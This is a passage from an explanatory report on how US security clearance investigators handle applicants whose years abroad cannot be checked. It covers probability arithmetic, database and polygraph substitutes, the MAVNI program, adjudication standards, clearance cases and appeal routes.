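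The other 70 agents would pass, along with 97,902 innocent applicants. The chance that someone with a clean result is an agent is therefore 70 divided by 97,972, or about 0.07 percent, compared with 0.10 percent before the check. If *p* is the starting chance, *d* the share of agents the check detects and *f* the share of innocent people it flags, then

chance after a clean result = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

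The second column gives the figures for a starting chance of 2 percent, which might apply if investigators already had a specific reason for suspicion.

| Per 100,000 applicants (invented figures) | Starting chance 0.1% | Starting chance 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 100 | 2,000 |
| Agents flagged | 30 | 600 |
| Innocent people flagged | 1,998 | 1,960 |
| Chance that a flagged person is an agent | 1.5% | 23% |
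| Chance after a clean result | 0.07% | 1.4% |

In both columns, a clean result lowers the chance that the applicant is an agent by a little less than a third. If that chance was low to begin with, an adjudicator who never gets the result loses very little reassurance. At a starting chance of 2 percent, an applicant with a clean result is still 14 times as likely to be an agent as an unchecked person in the first column.

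The example may still overstate how useful foreign checks are. Since 1990, 37 people on Herbig's list had a clearance when they began to spy. The Defense Department alone had about 2.1 million cleared people in 2000, so the known cases amount to fewer than 1 in 50,000. Many spies may have escaped notice, but the true total would have to be more than 50 times the known one to reach 1 in 1,000 cleared people, and that total would include people who were loyal when they applied.

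The argument for the check is stronger when one considers all the applicants together, because it would identify 30 of the 100 agents, and a single agent like Montes can do enormous damage. But if agencies refused everyone the check flagged, they would turn away about 67 innocent people for each agent they stopped. Treating a flag as a reason to ask further questions would be more defensible.

### What would change the result

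The missing information would matter much more if the check were more accurate. If the check detected 90 percent of agents instead of 30 percent, a clean result would lower the chance that an applicant is an agent from 0.10 percent to about 0.01 percent. If it still detected 30 percent but wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 1,000, about 23 percent of the people it flagged would be agents, even with the same low starting chance.

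The accuracy of a check depends heavily on who answers the questions. A former manager who now lives in Seattle might notice and report something odd, but a government can keep its own agents' police records clean. Suppose a check of those records flags none of its agents and 2 percent of everyone else. A clean result would slightly raise the chance that an applicant is an agent, from 0.100 to 0.102 percent. In that case, investigators who can't get the record lose nothing that would help them find an agent.

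The conclusion also changes if investigators are looking for ordinary problems, which are far more common than espionage. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10 percent of applicants are hiding something serious from their years abroad, such as a firing for theft, and that calls to former employers reveal half of these problems and wrongly flag 2 percent of the other applicants. About 74 percent of the people flagged would have a serious problem, and a clean result would lower the chance that an applicant was hiding one from 10 percent to about 5 percent. An investigator who calls a bank in Toronto is therefore much more likely to uncover dishonesty at work than espionage.

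## What can replace checks made abroad

When investigators can't do checks in the country where an applicant lived, they can look in the United States for evidence about the applicant's time there. They can search intelligence databases, read the applicant's immigration file, hold a longer interview, give a polygraph test, and look for publications and online traces. These checks can often confirm where someone was and can identify people an American agency already suspects, but they rarely reveal what a former boss or neighbor would have known.

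The case manager for the applicant from Chengdu had good reason not to ask the Chinese police about her. Suppose she worked at a software company in Shanghai until 2018 and then came to the United States for a doctorate. Investigators want to know whether she held that job, why she left, whether the police ever arrested her, and whether Chinese intelligence ever approached her.

### Intelligence databases

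The Defense Department has a standard search for this purpose, the National Intelligence Agency Check. It covers nine databases, according to *Tiwari et al v. Mattis*, a 2019 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington about the screening of immigrant soldiers.

| Databases | What they cover | Chance of an entry on a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Three indexes of clearances and past investigations | People the government has already vetted | Very low |
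| Contract linguist records | Linguists who have worked for the military | Very low |
| FBI name check and national crime database | FBI files, wanted people and mostly American criminal records | Low, unless something happened in the US |
| CIA name traces and Defense Department counterintelligence records | People who have come to those agencies' attention | Low, but an entry could be important |
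| Foreign terrorist tracking records | Terrorism suspects and their associates | Very low |

The CIA and counterintelligence searches matter most for the applicant from Chengdu. They might show that her old manager worked for Chinese intelligence, which nobody in Shanghai would tell an American investigator. But they can help only if she or someone close to her had already attracted an American agency's attention. An ordinary firing for theft would not appear in any of the nine searches.

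A search for a common Chinese name may also return records of dozens of other people, because Chinese names lose their distinguishing characters when written in Latin letters. If the applicant uses a false name, as the Army translator did, the search may return nothing. There don't seem to be any published error rates for searches by name.

### The immigration file

Immigration authorities already have a file on a naturalized citizen, which gives her an advantage over a native-born American who has lived abroad. The file may contain visa and green card applications, fingerprints, photographs, interview notes and copies of foreign documents. Applicants for immigrant visas also list where they have lived since the age of 16.

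The file is useful mainly because it is old. If the applicant told a consular officer in 2018 that she worked for the Shanghai company, she probably did so long before she thought of applying for a clearance. An investigator can compare that answer with her SF-86 and ask about any differences.

However, most of the file consists of what the applicant told the government, so it was no safeguard in the Army translator's case. The file may also lack a foreign police certificate, because most people who move from a student visa to a green card without leaving the United States don't have to submit one.

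Some files contain the results of earlier security inquiries. Under Department of Homeland Security (DHS) guidance, an immigration officer who sees a possible national security concern is supposed to contact whoever holds the information and find out the results of any investigation and why any earlier one was closed. These results could save a clearance investigator a lot of work, but officers make such inquiries only when something has already raised a concern.

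Investigators must also interpret negative entries carefully. In the *Tiwari* case, the Defense Department's chief of personnel security said that some recruits had received fraudulent visas to attend universities that did not exist. The only example he could give at trial was the University of Northern New Jersey, which DHS had invented to catch dishonest visa brokers. The judge did not accept that students whom the government had deceived were a threat to national security.

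Naturalization vetting has become stricter since 2025, but the changes add little information about applicants' lives abroad. In August 2025, U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) ended a general waiver of neighborhood investigations that dated from 1991. Its officers now decide case by case whether to ask for letters from an applicant's neighbors, employers and co-workers, or to investigate in person. The law directs them to the places where the applicant lived and worked for at least the previous five years. For someone on the ordinary route to citizenship, nearly all of those years were in the United States. A clearance investigator might therefore obtain letters that USCIS collected about the applicant's life in the United States, but none about earlier years abroad.

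Changes to visa vetting may eventually help investigators more. The State Department has asked most visa applicants for their social media accounts since 2019, and in June 2025 it told student visa applicants to make their profiles public. But someone who came in 2018 arrived before either rule, and most students who arrived in 2025 won't be citizens for years.

### A longer interview

A counterintelligence specialist can ask the applicant questions that an ordinary investigator might not think of, such as who paid for a conference trip or whether an official ever invited her to tea to talk about her research. The applicant can also describe her office, her manager and her route to work. If a former colleague now in California independently describes the same office, that is good evidence that the applicant worked there.

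The interview cannot reveal a fact the applicant wants to hide unless she makes a mistake or decides to admit it. Most people are bad at telling when someone is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined about 200 studies and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent.

Cultural differences may make an applicant's behavior harder to interpret. *Behavioral, Psychological and Physiological Aspects of Security Evaluations* (2006), a research agenda, calls for studies of how culture, language and gender affect security evaluations. An applicant who avoids eye contact with an official may only be showing respect. A specialist should therefore concentrate on details that someone else can confirm and give little weight to how the applicant behaves.

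### The polygraph

A polygraph records a person's breathing, sweating and heart activity while an examiner asks questions. The examiner then judges whether the reactions suggest deception. The test can't confirm a date or produce a witness, but people sometimes admit things before, during or after it. CIA polygraphs were an important source of evidence in Carney's study.

The National Academies' review, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident can separate liars from truthful people at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection", provided the people tested haven't been trained to beat the test. Screening is harder because the examiner doesn't know whether there is anything to find and has to ask broad questions. "Have you ever had unauthorized contact with a foreign intelligence service?" is much less clear than "Did you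 take the money from the safe?"

The review used a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, including ten spies, to illustrate the problem. It assumed accuracy slightly above the median of the studies it examined.

| Result | Strict test, to catch most spies | Lenient test, to avoid false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Innocent people who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 38 of 9,990 |
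| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 5% |
| Chance that someone who passes is a spy | 0.02% | 0.08% |

Passing the strict test lowers the chance that someone is a spy from 0.1 percent to about 0.02 percent, which is more reassuring than a clean result from the hypothetical foreign check in the previous section. But an agency using the test would have to investigate or turn away about 200 innocent people for each spy it caught.

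Later research has not settled the matter. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) reviewed the studies published after the National Academies' report and concluded that its findings still held. A meta-analysis by Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021) was more favorable to polygraphs, but it mainly concerned their use in criminal justice, where examiners can ask about a known crime.

The assumption that spies have no training is also doubtful. Ana Montes, who had practiced for polygraphs in Cuba, passed one in 1994 while she was spying.

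An innocent applicant with family in China may also have more reason than most to be nervous. The psychologist Ewout Meijer told The Intercept (2023) that a strong emotional reaction could mean that someone is lying, or that they are truthful and afraid of not being believed. Warner, a defender of these tests, replied that examiners could not tell truthful people from deceptive ones if the reactions did not correlate with deception. Both points are reasonable, but a correlation that helps investigate one theft can still produce hundreds of false alarms when an agency screens thousands of people.

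DCSA is researching newer methods. Its fiscal year 2026 budget documents describe collecting field data on a test that looks for deception in eye movements, according to Biometric Update's *Eye movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization*. The agency has been less clear about AI. Sternstein (2026) reports in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* that declassified slides described tools that would analyze text, voices and faces to estimate trustworthiness. DCSA then told Sternstein that its current polygraph research does not use generative AI, large language models, or analysis of voices or facial expressions. It did not address other models in the slides that were meant to find deceptive patterns in speech and writing.

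### Publications and online traces

Researchers leave more public records of their work than most applicants. If the applicant from Chengdu published a paper in 2017 that named the Shanghai company as her employer, investigators have a dated record that she could hardly have invented to get her clearance. Her co-authors are possible references, and some may now live in the United States. But the paper won't show why she left the company.

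Investigators can also read public social media posts. A 2016 directive from the Director of National Intelligence allows this but does not let them ask for passwords. They might find little in her case, because WeChat, the main Chinese messaging app, is mostly private.

The greater danger is that investigators or their software will misread what they find, an issue that came into dispute in 2026. The Pentagon's inspector general found that two people overseeing more than 27,000 academic research awards were not enough to check researchers' foreign ties. In January, the Pentagon told its AI office to look for automated vetting tools, according to C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026). *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants for links* (Graham, 2026) reports that the Transportation Department has also started using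 AI to look for grant applicants' links to foreign adversaries. These checks are for research funding rather than clearances, but they rely on the same kind of public evidence.

Critics pointed to mistakes in the House Select Committee on China's *Fox in the Henhouse*, a report prepared partly with AI. The report identified about 1,400 papers that acknowledged Pentagon support and involved Chinese institutions. University representatives told C4ISRNET that it named a Wuhan laboratory as the sponsor of nine essays, although the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal funding. The report also treated a Chinese author's paper on transistors as Pentagon-funded because the paper cited work the US military had paid for.

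Two mistakes among 1,400 papers don't establish an error rate, but similar mistakes could easily harm a clearance applicant. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities said that investigators had earlier confused co-authorship with direct contact, and old ties with current ones. A paper with 40 authors might link an applicant to a military laboratory whose staff she has never met.

Supporters of automated screening mostly agree that people should make the final judgment. David Cattler, who led DCSA until September 2025, said the tools are very useful for finding patterns in large datasets but analysts must assess context and intent. Jeffrey Stoff, a former intelligence analyst, would use AI to compare the organizations in researchers' disclosures with lists of banned ones, and have people check the results. It is less clear whether an office with two overseers can check such results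 properly. Outsiders can't easily find out, because the Pentagon does not disclose its criteria or how it weighs them.

### Continuous vetting

Continuous vetting can't fill a gap in someone's past, because it looks for new problems, mostly in American records. It might reveal that the applicant from Chengdu declared bankruptcy in 2028, but it would not reveal an arrest in 2017 or a deposit in a Shanghai bank account.

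Continuous vetting is worth having because most known spies seem to have started spying after they applied for a clearance. But a spy who pays her bills and avoids arrest may never trigger an alert.

It is hard to judge how well the system works. The Performance Accountability Council rates the government's progress on managing risk as "Poor", partly because improvements to continuous vetting are late. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that contractors have asked DCSA for more data on how it handles and resolves alerts. A count of alerts alone would not help much, because one late payment can produce an alert, and so can a serious crime.

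### The Army's large-scale test

The Army has used most of these checks together on thousands of people who grew up abroad. From 2009 to 2017, it recruited 10,892 immigrants with language or medical skills through the Military Accessions Vital to the National Interest (MAVNI) program.

The first recruits received no special screening. In February 2010 James Clapper, then the Pentagon's top intelligence official, called this "an unacceptable vulnerability", according to DoD OIG (2017), the Defense Department's inspector general. From February 2012, every applicant had to go through three checks:

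- The full background investigation for a Top Secret clearance, even if the recruit's job didn't require one.
- The National Intelligence Agency Check of nine databases.
- A counterintelligence review. If the other checks raised concerns, a specialist could interview the recruit about them. If doubts remained, the recruit could agree to a polygraph. The Pentagon keeps most of the review's other steps secret.

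This was more than the Pentagon required of other people seeking its highest clearances, but it did not consider the package a full replacement for time in the United States. When it extended the program in 2010, one condition was that recruits should not be considered for clearances until they had lived in the country or served long enough for a thorough investigation.

According to DoD OIG, the background investigations found recruits who had roommates with terrorist links, had close contact with foreign intelligence services, or expressed support for terrorist groups. DoD OIG doesn't say how many, and some of its examples may describe the same person. For example, it separately lists a weapons case on a college campus, recruits who declined US citizenship, and a recruit who would support his home country in a crisis. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington described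 one man who matched all three. Investigators could learn about his behavior on an American campus without asking anyone abroad.

Overall results are harder to interpret. A Pentagon official told the court that 13 percent of MAVNI soldiers had been found unsuitable for service or ineligible for classified information, while only 1 percent of others had been denied a clearance. The judge called the comparison meaningless because the 13 percent figure combined two different decisions and the official could not separate them.

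Officials also acknowledged that prosecutors had never brought charges, for espionage or any other crime, against a MAVNI soldier who became a citizen. This is weak evidence about the quality of the screening, because known spies are so rare among cleared people that 10,892 recruits would probably include none even if the extra checks caught nobody.

The best-known suspect was Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student who enlisted but never reached basic training. Prosecutors said he had been working with a Chinese intelligence officer but denied contact with a foreign government, both on his security form and in an interview with an Army officer. The FBI had begun investigating in 2015 or 2016, and a jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as a Chinese agent. His case suggests that an FBI name check can be more useful than an interview when the FBI already suspects the applicant, but it is not public whether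 the Army's checks would have caught him without the investigation.

There may have been other cases. Pentagon witnesses said that classified reviews had found attempts by hostile governments to place agents in the program or recruit soldiers already in it, but the judge did not read those reviews. The Pentagon repeated the database search every two years until the court barred it from doing so for many soldiers who had become citizens. The Pentagon gave the court no evidence that the repeat searches would find anything the first round had missed.

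### How long the Army's checks took

Zilly's *Pretrial Order* lists the facts that both sides of the court case accepted about the 17 soldiers who sued. For 15 of them, it gives the dates when they enlisted and when officials decided whether they were suitable for service, which give some idea of the delays.

| Year of enlistment | Soldiers | Shortest wait | Longest wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
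| 2012–2014 | 5 | 80 days | 253 days | 162 days |
| 2015 | 8 | 294 days | 1,003 days | 662 days |
| 2016 | 2 | 681 days | 725 days | 703 days |

These soldiers were not a random sample, and some started training before the decision. Missing foreign records can't explain the whole increase, because the Army's recruitment goal rose from at most 1,500 a year in 2012 to 5,000 in 2016, and the rules changed again that September. The same three checks took less than three months for one soldier from Nepal and almost three years for one from the Philippines, so the size of the queue may have mattered more than the country.

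By October 2018, ten of the 17 soldiers had clearances. Five had access to the most closely held intelligence, three of them from India, one from Kosovo and one from Cameroon. Officials were still considering four requests and had found one soldier, from China, unsuitable for service. The other two had no formal request pending. None of the three soldiers from China had a clearance, but the group is too small to show whether their country of origin was the reason.

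These cases show that a childhood abroad doesn't have to prevent someone from getting even a very high clearance. But the screening left other recruits waiting for years. *These Recruits Were Promised Citizenship in Exchange for Military Service* (2021), a Military.com article, reports that legal advocates estimated about 100 were still in the process in March 2021. In Documented's *Heightened Security Checks for Foreign Military Recruits Leave Many in Limbo* (2019), a Pentagon spokesperson said recruitment ended partly because accurate information was lacking from countries without data-sharing agreements. The Pentagon evidently did not think the three American checks had solved that problem.

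### Whether AI and faster processing help

In June 2026, DCSA said that AI was cutting background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). An official said the agency was trying to have AI make "little tiny decisions" and then bring the results to a person. For example, AI might check whether a credit report belongs to the right applicant before an investigator reads it.

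AI could shorten an ordinary case considerably, since much of the wait comes from people sorting and reviewing files, but it can't make a former manager in Shanghai answer a letter. Suppose the American records in a case take 60 days and an embassy takes 200 days to reply. If AI reduces the 60 days to one, the case will still take 200 days unless the agency decides to proceed without the reply.

The government's own computer systems may also limit the gains. GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2026) reports that DCSA's main system for background investigations was supposed to be complete in 2019 but has been repeatedly delayed. On *In The News*, the law firm Tully Legal's page of press coverage, a lawyer named Kuhn warns that inaccurate results could slow investigations. He also thinks people need to judge context, mitigating facts and credibility.

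For someone who has lived abroad, the more serious risk is that software will treat a lack of records as evidence of a clean history. Agencies already use a service called eVetting to automate decisions in less complex cases. A newcomer with few American records could appear to be one of these cases unless the software accounts for which years each search covered.

AI could be more useful for finding substitutes. It could translate the applicant's old documents, compare her visa application with her SF-86, and search publications for former colleagues who now live in the United States. An investigator would still have to confirm that these people had worked with her and interview them. If AI saves investigators time on routine American records, they could spend it on those interviews, which are more likely than another database search to explain why she left the company in Shanghai.

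## Does missing information justify refusing a clearance?

Suppose investigators have tried every check they can do in the United States and still can't confirm part of an applicant's life abroad. The argument for refusing the clearance has five premises:

1. Officials may grant eligibility only if they positively find that the applicant is trustworthy enough.
2. To make that finding, they need verified facts about the applicant's past.
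3. For some people who have lived abroad for a long time, investigators can't get those facts.
4. No other evidence replaces them well enough.
5. Officials must resolve any doubt in favor of national security.

If all five premises are true, officials should refuse the clearance, or at least delay it until they have the missing information. An agency that reasons this way is probably acting lawfully, because it has wide discretion and nobody has a right to a clearance. But the argument is much more persuasive when the missing information is about the last few years than when it is about the applicant's childhood.

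### What officials have to find

The need for a positive finding is well established. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court wrote that clearance decisions "should err, if they must, on the side of denials". *Case No. PSH-24-0099* (Thompson, 2024), an Energy Department administrative judge's decision, adds that the standard implies a presumption against granting a clearance.

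Officials have to find that an applicant is an acceptable risk, not that the applicant is loyal. The standard therefore doesn't require proof of loyalty, which nobody can give, according to SEAD 4. The executive order on contractors' clearances states that a decision is "in no sense" a determination about loyalty. Officials can judge whether a risk is acceptable without knowing everything about a person. For example, they clear people from Ohio without asking anyone what those people did 20 years ago.

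### How much of a life officials must verify

Officials have good reason to want to confirm what applicants tell them. The Army translator repeated a false life story for seven years, and applicants in Carney's study usually understated the problems that led to a denial. The Security Executive Agent tells adjudicators to consider "all available, reliable information", and an applicant's own account is not always reliable.

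However, SEAD 4 requires adjudicators to consider only "available" information, and the "sufficient period" they must examine need not reach back to childhood. Old or youthful misconduct also usually counts for less. Learning that an applicant stole a bicycle in Chengdu at 16 would hardly affect an adjudicator's decision, so not learning about it does little harm.

Some old facts stay important. An applicant who invented an identity at 25 is still using it at 45, so investigators should confirm an applicant's identity however long ago she lived abroad. An intelligence service that recruited a student may still be in touch with her decades later, though a routine check of her old school would probably not reveal the recruitment.

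### Whether the facts are really out of reach

Sometimes investigators lack facts because they haven't found the right person to ask. A former roommate who now lives in Boston may know as much about an applicant's life in Singapore as anyone still there. An agency that wants to refuse a clearance over missing facts should first be able to show that it looked for such people.

Even a careful search will leave information missing for some applicants, and the reason it is missing matters. Under SEAD 4, a "failure without reasonable cause" to cooperate normally leads to refusal. An applicant who won't sign a release for her former employer has created the gap herself. But an applicant has reasonable cause if she can't get a reliable police certificate from Iran, or if her case manager decided that contacting the Chinese police would be too dangerous.

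The substitutes may also be inadequate, since none of them reliably reveals what a former boss would know. SEAD 4 also prohibits agencies from acting against an applicant on an examiner's reading of polygraph charts when there is no other significant information.

Yet the remaining evidence can be sufficient under the government's rules. SEAD 4 provides for deviations, which let agencies grant a clearance despite a significant gap in the investigation. In practice, most of the Army's immigrant recruits who sued got clearances despite growing up abroad.

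Supporters of refusal can answer that a deviation is optional, and that William Henderson, in ClearanceJobs, doubted the Americans at Oxford would get one. Most of the soldiers also got their clearances only after living and serving in the United States for several years, so their cases are weak evidence about someone who has just arrived.

### What counts as a doubt

SEAD 4 does not define doubt. If any unanswered question counted as doubt, nobody could get a clearance. Judges who decide contested cases take a middle position. In *ISCR Case No. 23-01531*, Katauskas (2026) wrote that he had drawn no inferences from "mere speculation or conjecture", but that the law permits some extrapolation about "potential, rather than actual, risk".

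When a fact is missing, the outcome can depend on who had to prove it. In contractor cases, judges still apply the Department of Defense directive *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), which requires the government to produce evidence for any allegation that the applicant disputes. The applicant must explain or rebut whatever she has admitted or the government has proved, and she has the final burden of persuading the judge.

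Suppose the government alleges that the applicant from Chengdu once worked for a Chinese ministry. If she denies it and the government has no evidence, the allegation should fail. But if she admits that her father works for a state-owned company and says his job has nothing to do with China's security services, she has to persuade the judge. If nobody in Chengdu will confirm what her father does, the missing evidence counts against her.

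A gap in coverage is harder to fit into this procedure because there may be no specific allegation for the applicant to dispute. None of the 13 guidelines lists missing coverage as a disqualifying condition, so an agency that refuses a clearance for that reason alone has to rely on the general standard.

An applicant who lived in China can reasonably object that she didn't cause the gap in her record, so it isn't evidence against her. The guideline on personal conduct lets adjudicators discount an accusation that is unsubstantiated or comes from an unreliable source. It would be strange to discount a Chinese police officer's accusation but count it against her when the officer doesn't answer a letter.

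Supporters of refusal reply that a clearance decision is about risk, so it doesn't matter whose fault a gap in the applicant's record is. They can add that a hostile intelligence service might choose people because nobody can check their past. If so, the gap would be some evidence against the applicant. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more common such gaps are among agents than among everyone else.

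The table uses invented figures, in which 100 of 100,000 applicants are concealed agents and 5 percent of the others have a past that nobody can check.

| Share of agents with an uncheckable past | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with an uncheckable past | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| Other applicants with an uncheckable past | 4,995 | 4,995 | 4,995 |
| Chance that someone with an uncheckable past is an agent | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% |
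| Innocent people refused for each agent stopped | 999 | 250 | 100 |

In the first column, agents are no more likely than anyone else to have a gap, so finding one does not change the odds that an applicant is an agent. In the last column, a gap makes an applicant about ten times as likely to be an agent, but 99 percent of the people with gaps are still innocent. Foreign intelligence services also have a reason to avoid using people with gaps, because their cases attract more scrutiny. Ana Montes and Kendall Myers, who spied for Cuba, had American lives that investigators could check.

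These numbers can't show how much risk is acceptable, and one foreign agent can do more damage than hundreds of refusals. But refusals also harm security when the government needs the applicant's skills, and adjudicators don't normally weigh that harm unless they are considering a waiver.

Refusal is easiest to defend for someone like the fast-track citizen in the earlier example. If nobody can confirm what he did before he arrived, an adjudicator has only 16 months of his adult life to judge. Refusal is hard to defend for the doctoral student from Poland, who had been in the United States for 12 years, if his identity is well established and the people who know him here speak well of him.

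Delay is a reasonable compromise if officials expect to learn something by waiting. An embassy might reply in four months, or a former colleague might move to Seattle next summer. Even if neither happens, an applicant who became a citizen through a fast-track process will have a longer American record in two years. But if an agency leaves a case open without expecting anything to change, it is in effect refusing the clearance without having to give reasons.

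### How officials weigh a known foreign tie

With a foreign tie, unlike a gap in the record, officials usually know the main facts and must judge whether someone could use the tie to influence the applicant.

Under Guideline B, on foreign influence, a foreign relative or friend is a concern only if the contact creates a "heightened risk" of pressure or exploitation, or the connection creates a potential conflict of interest. Judges consider whether the country has an authoritarian government, spies on the United States or has a terrorism problem, and whether the relative depends on that government. A sister who teaches in Madrid is therefore much less of a concern than one who works for a ministry in Beijing.

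The applicant can answer the concern by showing that the contact is casual and rare, that her relative's position makes pressure unlikely, or that her "deep and longstanding relationships and loyalties" in the United States would lead her to resolve any conflict in its favor. This last test is vague. In a 2008 article for ClearanceJobs, Henderson listed signs of loyalty that adjudicators might consider, including observing American holidays and socializing outside one's ethnic group. These are poor evidence of whether someone would give away secrets, since a spy could easily do both.

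Some applicants overcome serious foreign ties. In *ISCR Case No. 22-01731*, Malone (2023) granted a clearance to someone with ties to Iraq. Doubts about an applicant's honesty can be a bigger obstacle. In *ISCR Case No. 24-00213*, Hale (2025) found that an applicant had answered the concerns about foreign influence and foreign preference but not those about personal conduct.

### The professor from Spain

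Hale (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-00122*, decided the case of an engineering professor who was born in Spain, earned two degrees there and came to the United States in 2002. The professor then earned a doctorate, became a citizen in 2014 and received one of the government's highest awards for young scientists. He applied for his first clearance on July 18, 2023, and the Defense Department took 738 days to send him its objections. He represented himself and won 322 days later, on June 12, 2026.

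The government made seven allegations about foreign influence. Two were about American companies he had started with former doctoral students from China. The other five were about two Spanish companies he advised and three advisory bodies connected to the Spanish government. The government argued that some of this work also showed a preference for Spain or conflicted with the duties of a clearance holder.

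The only allegation that went back to his youth was that he had served on a Spanish institute's advisory committee since October 1999. He explained that he had been an undergraduate there in the late 1990s and had joined its board only about five years before the hearing. None of the allegations concerned his Spanish school, his old neighbors or anything investigators couldn't confirm about his first two decades. The government also didn't object to his parents in Spain, his Spanish passport or a recent sabbatical in an allied country.

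By the time of the decision, most of the ties had weakened. One former student had left the first company, and the other had cut the professor's stake in the second from 30 percent to 5 percent. The professor resigned from two of the Spanish boards on April 1, 2026, 13 days after the hearing and one day before the deadline for new evidence. Hale found that Spain posed little risk and that the professor's career, home and family gave him deep ties to the United States. Hale also gave the professor credit for disclosing his foreign work.

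Hale was fairly generous to the professor. He wrote that the professor had cut off all contact with his former students, although the professor had eaten lunch with one in December 2025. Hale also mentioned no resignation from one of the Spanish companies, which had promised the professor a stake of about 0.5 percent.

The professor was an unusually accomplished applicant from a friendly country, so his success doesn't show how most naturalized scientists fare. But his case does show that a tie can be easier to resolve than missing information. He could end his role on a board by writing a letter, whereas an applicant with two unconfirmed years in Singapore has to find a witness or wait.

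### When unverified foreign facts counted against someone

The applicant whose case Katauskas decided was born in Somalia in 1974, fled the civil war in 1991 and spent much of the next ten years in Kenya, partly in refugee camps. He came to the United States in 2001, became a citizen in 2006 and worked for 14 years as a medical translator. In March 2023 he applied for a clearance to work as a contract linguist. Katauskas refused it in August 2026, more than three years later.

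American investigators had almost no access to the applicant's early life, but the government made no allegations about it. Its case concerned his money and relationships since 2004.

Some of the missing facts did involve Somalia. Three of the translator's stepchildren had moved there, and he had sent them money. He testified that they were US citizens and had since returned to the United States, but he had no documents to prove it. He had also transferred about $52,000 to Somalia for a house that his former partner was building. He said the money was hers, but no one corroborated this. Katauskas noted both problems and found that nothing removed the concern about foreign influence.

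Better evidence might not have changed the result. Katauskas reasoned that even if the money was hers, the transfers showed that the translator still had a bond with her and with Somalia. He also didn't believe that the translator had stopped talking to the stepchildren, even if they had returned.

The translator's changing story hurt his case more. At the hearing, he gave dates for his relationships that differed from those on his application and in an earlier counterintelligence questionnaire. Katauskas believed the earlier dates, partly because the new ones conveniently explained away the government's concerns.

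Much of the missing proof was probably in the United States. The former partner lived there and could have given a statement about the money, and the stepchildren could have shown their passports. The translator could therefore have filled some of the gaps himself, and he needed documents because he no longer had the credibility to persuade the judge without them.

A judge may take the same approach in a case with no foreign issue. In a 2023 denial based on personal conduct, a judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which hears contractors' cases, accepted little of an applicant's testimony without independent verification because the applicant had given several versions of events. Consistency is especially important for people with long gaps in their records, since an adjudicator may have only their word for those years.

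In the Energy Department case, American records contradicted what an applicant said about a foreign contact. The applicant, a scientist who became a citizen in 2015, had worked at the department's facilities for more than 20 years. He told an investigator that a former girlfriend from his home country had worked for a company that made floor polish, but he couldn't remember its name. Counterintelligence officers found that her visa applications listed two companies and two universities. He said he and the woman had never discussed where she used to work.

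He had also left several trips to his home country off his questionnaire. He said he left a laboratory because of a lack of funding, but its records stated that he had resigned to avoid being fired. Thompson denied the clearance. The government had learned about the jobs and the girlfriend's past from records in the United States, so it did not need answers from a foreign employer or police force.

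### What an applicant can appeal

An applicant can contest a formal refusal but usually can't contest a delay. For contractors, the Department of Defense directive requires the government to send a statement of reasons before it refuses a clearance. The applicant has 20 days to answer each allegation under oath. An applicant who wants a hearing must ask for one in that answer, or a judge may decide the case from the written file.

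At the hearing, the applicant can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine people who have spoken against him, which gives him some protection against accusations from abroad. If a former manager in Shanghai accuses him of theft but can't come to testify, the judge can consider the statement only under narrow exceptions. If the judge does, the applicant must receive a summary of it, and only the head of the department can make the final decision to refuse the clearance.

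If the judge refuses the clearance, the applicant has 15 days to file an appeal. The government can also appeal if it loses. The Appeal Board looks for serious errors in the judge's findings, reasoning or procedure, and it accepts no new evidence. If an applicant finds an old roommate from Singapore a week after the record closes, it is too late to use her testimony in that case. He should look for witnesses as soon as he applies, without waiting for the government to object.

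| What happens | What a contractor's employee can do |
|---|---|
| The government proposes to refuse the clearance | Answer within 20 days and ask for a hearing |
| The judge refuses it | Appeal within 15 days, without new evidence |
| The refusal becomes final | Reapply through an employer one year after the first refusal |
| The government withdraws an interim clearance during the investigation | No hearing under the directive |
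| The employer cancels the job before a hearing begins | Usually nothing, because the case ends |
| The agency refuses access to the most closely held intelligence | Use that agency's own procedure, if it has one |
| The investigation stays open for years | No hearing, because there is no decision |

The last row matters most for people who have lived abroad. Under the directive, officials are supposed to act promptly once they can't clear someone, but they have no deadline for sending the statement of reasons. The professor from Spain waited more than two years for his, although he kept his university job while he waited. A company that needs someone to start work in six months may give up on the applicant, who then has no refusal to appeal.

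An applicant who is denied a clearance and reapplies must show that the original problem has been fixed or has become less serious. If the problem was missing information, a new witness or another year in the United States would help.

Other agencies have their own procedures. At the Energy Department, an applicant can either let a local manager decide from the existing file or ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. ClearanceJobs' *Navigating DOE Security Clearance Appeals* (2025) recommends the hearing in most cases.

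Courts rarely offer another way to challenge a refusal. In *Egan*, the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a clearance denial, and courts have generally declined to review the merits too. An applicant is therefore unlikely to persuade a federal judge that an agency gave too much weight to two missing years. Constitutional claims, such as discrimination, raise different questions.

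## Waiting periods and other rules for whole groups

The government could make everyone in a certain group wait, instead of judging what is missing from each applicant's record. For example, it could require people born in certain countries to be citizens for five years before they can get a clearance. Such a rule takes little work to apply, because nobody has to look for an old roommate or decide what an unanswered letter means. Applicants would also know the date their wait ends. The professor from Spain had no such date during the two years he waited to hear the government's objections.

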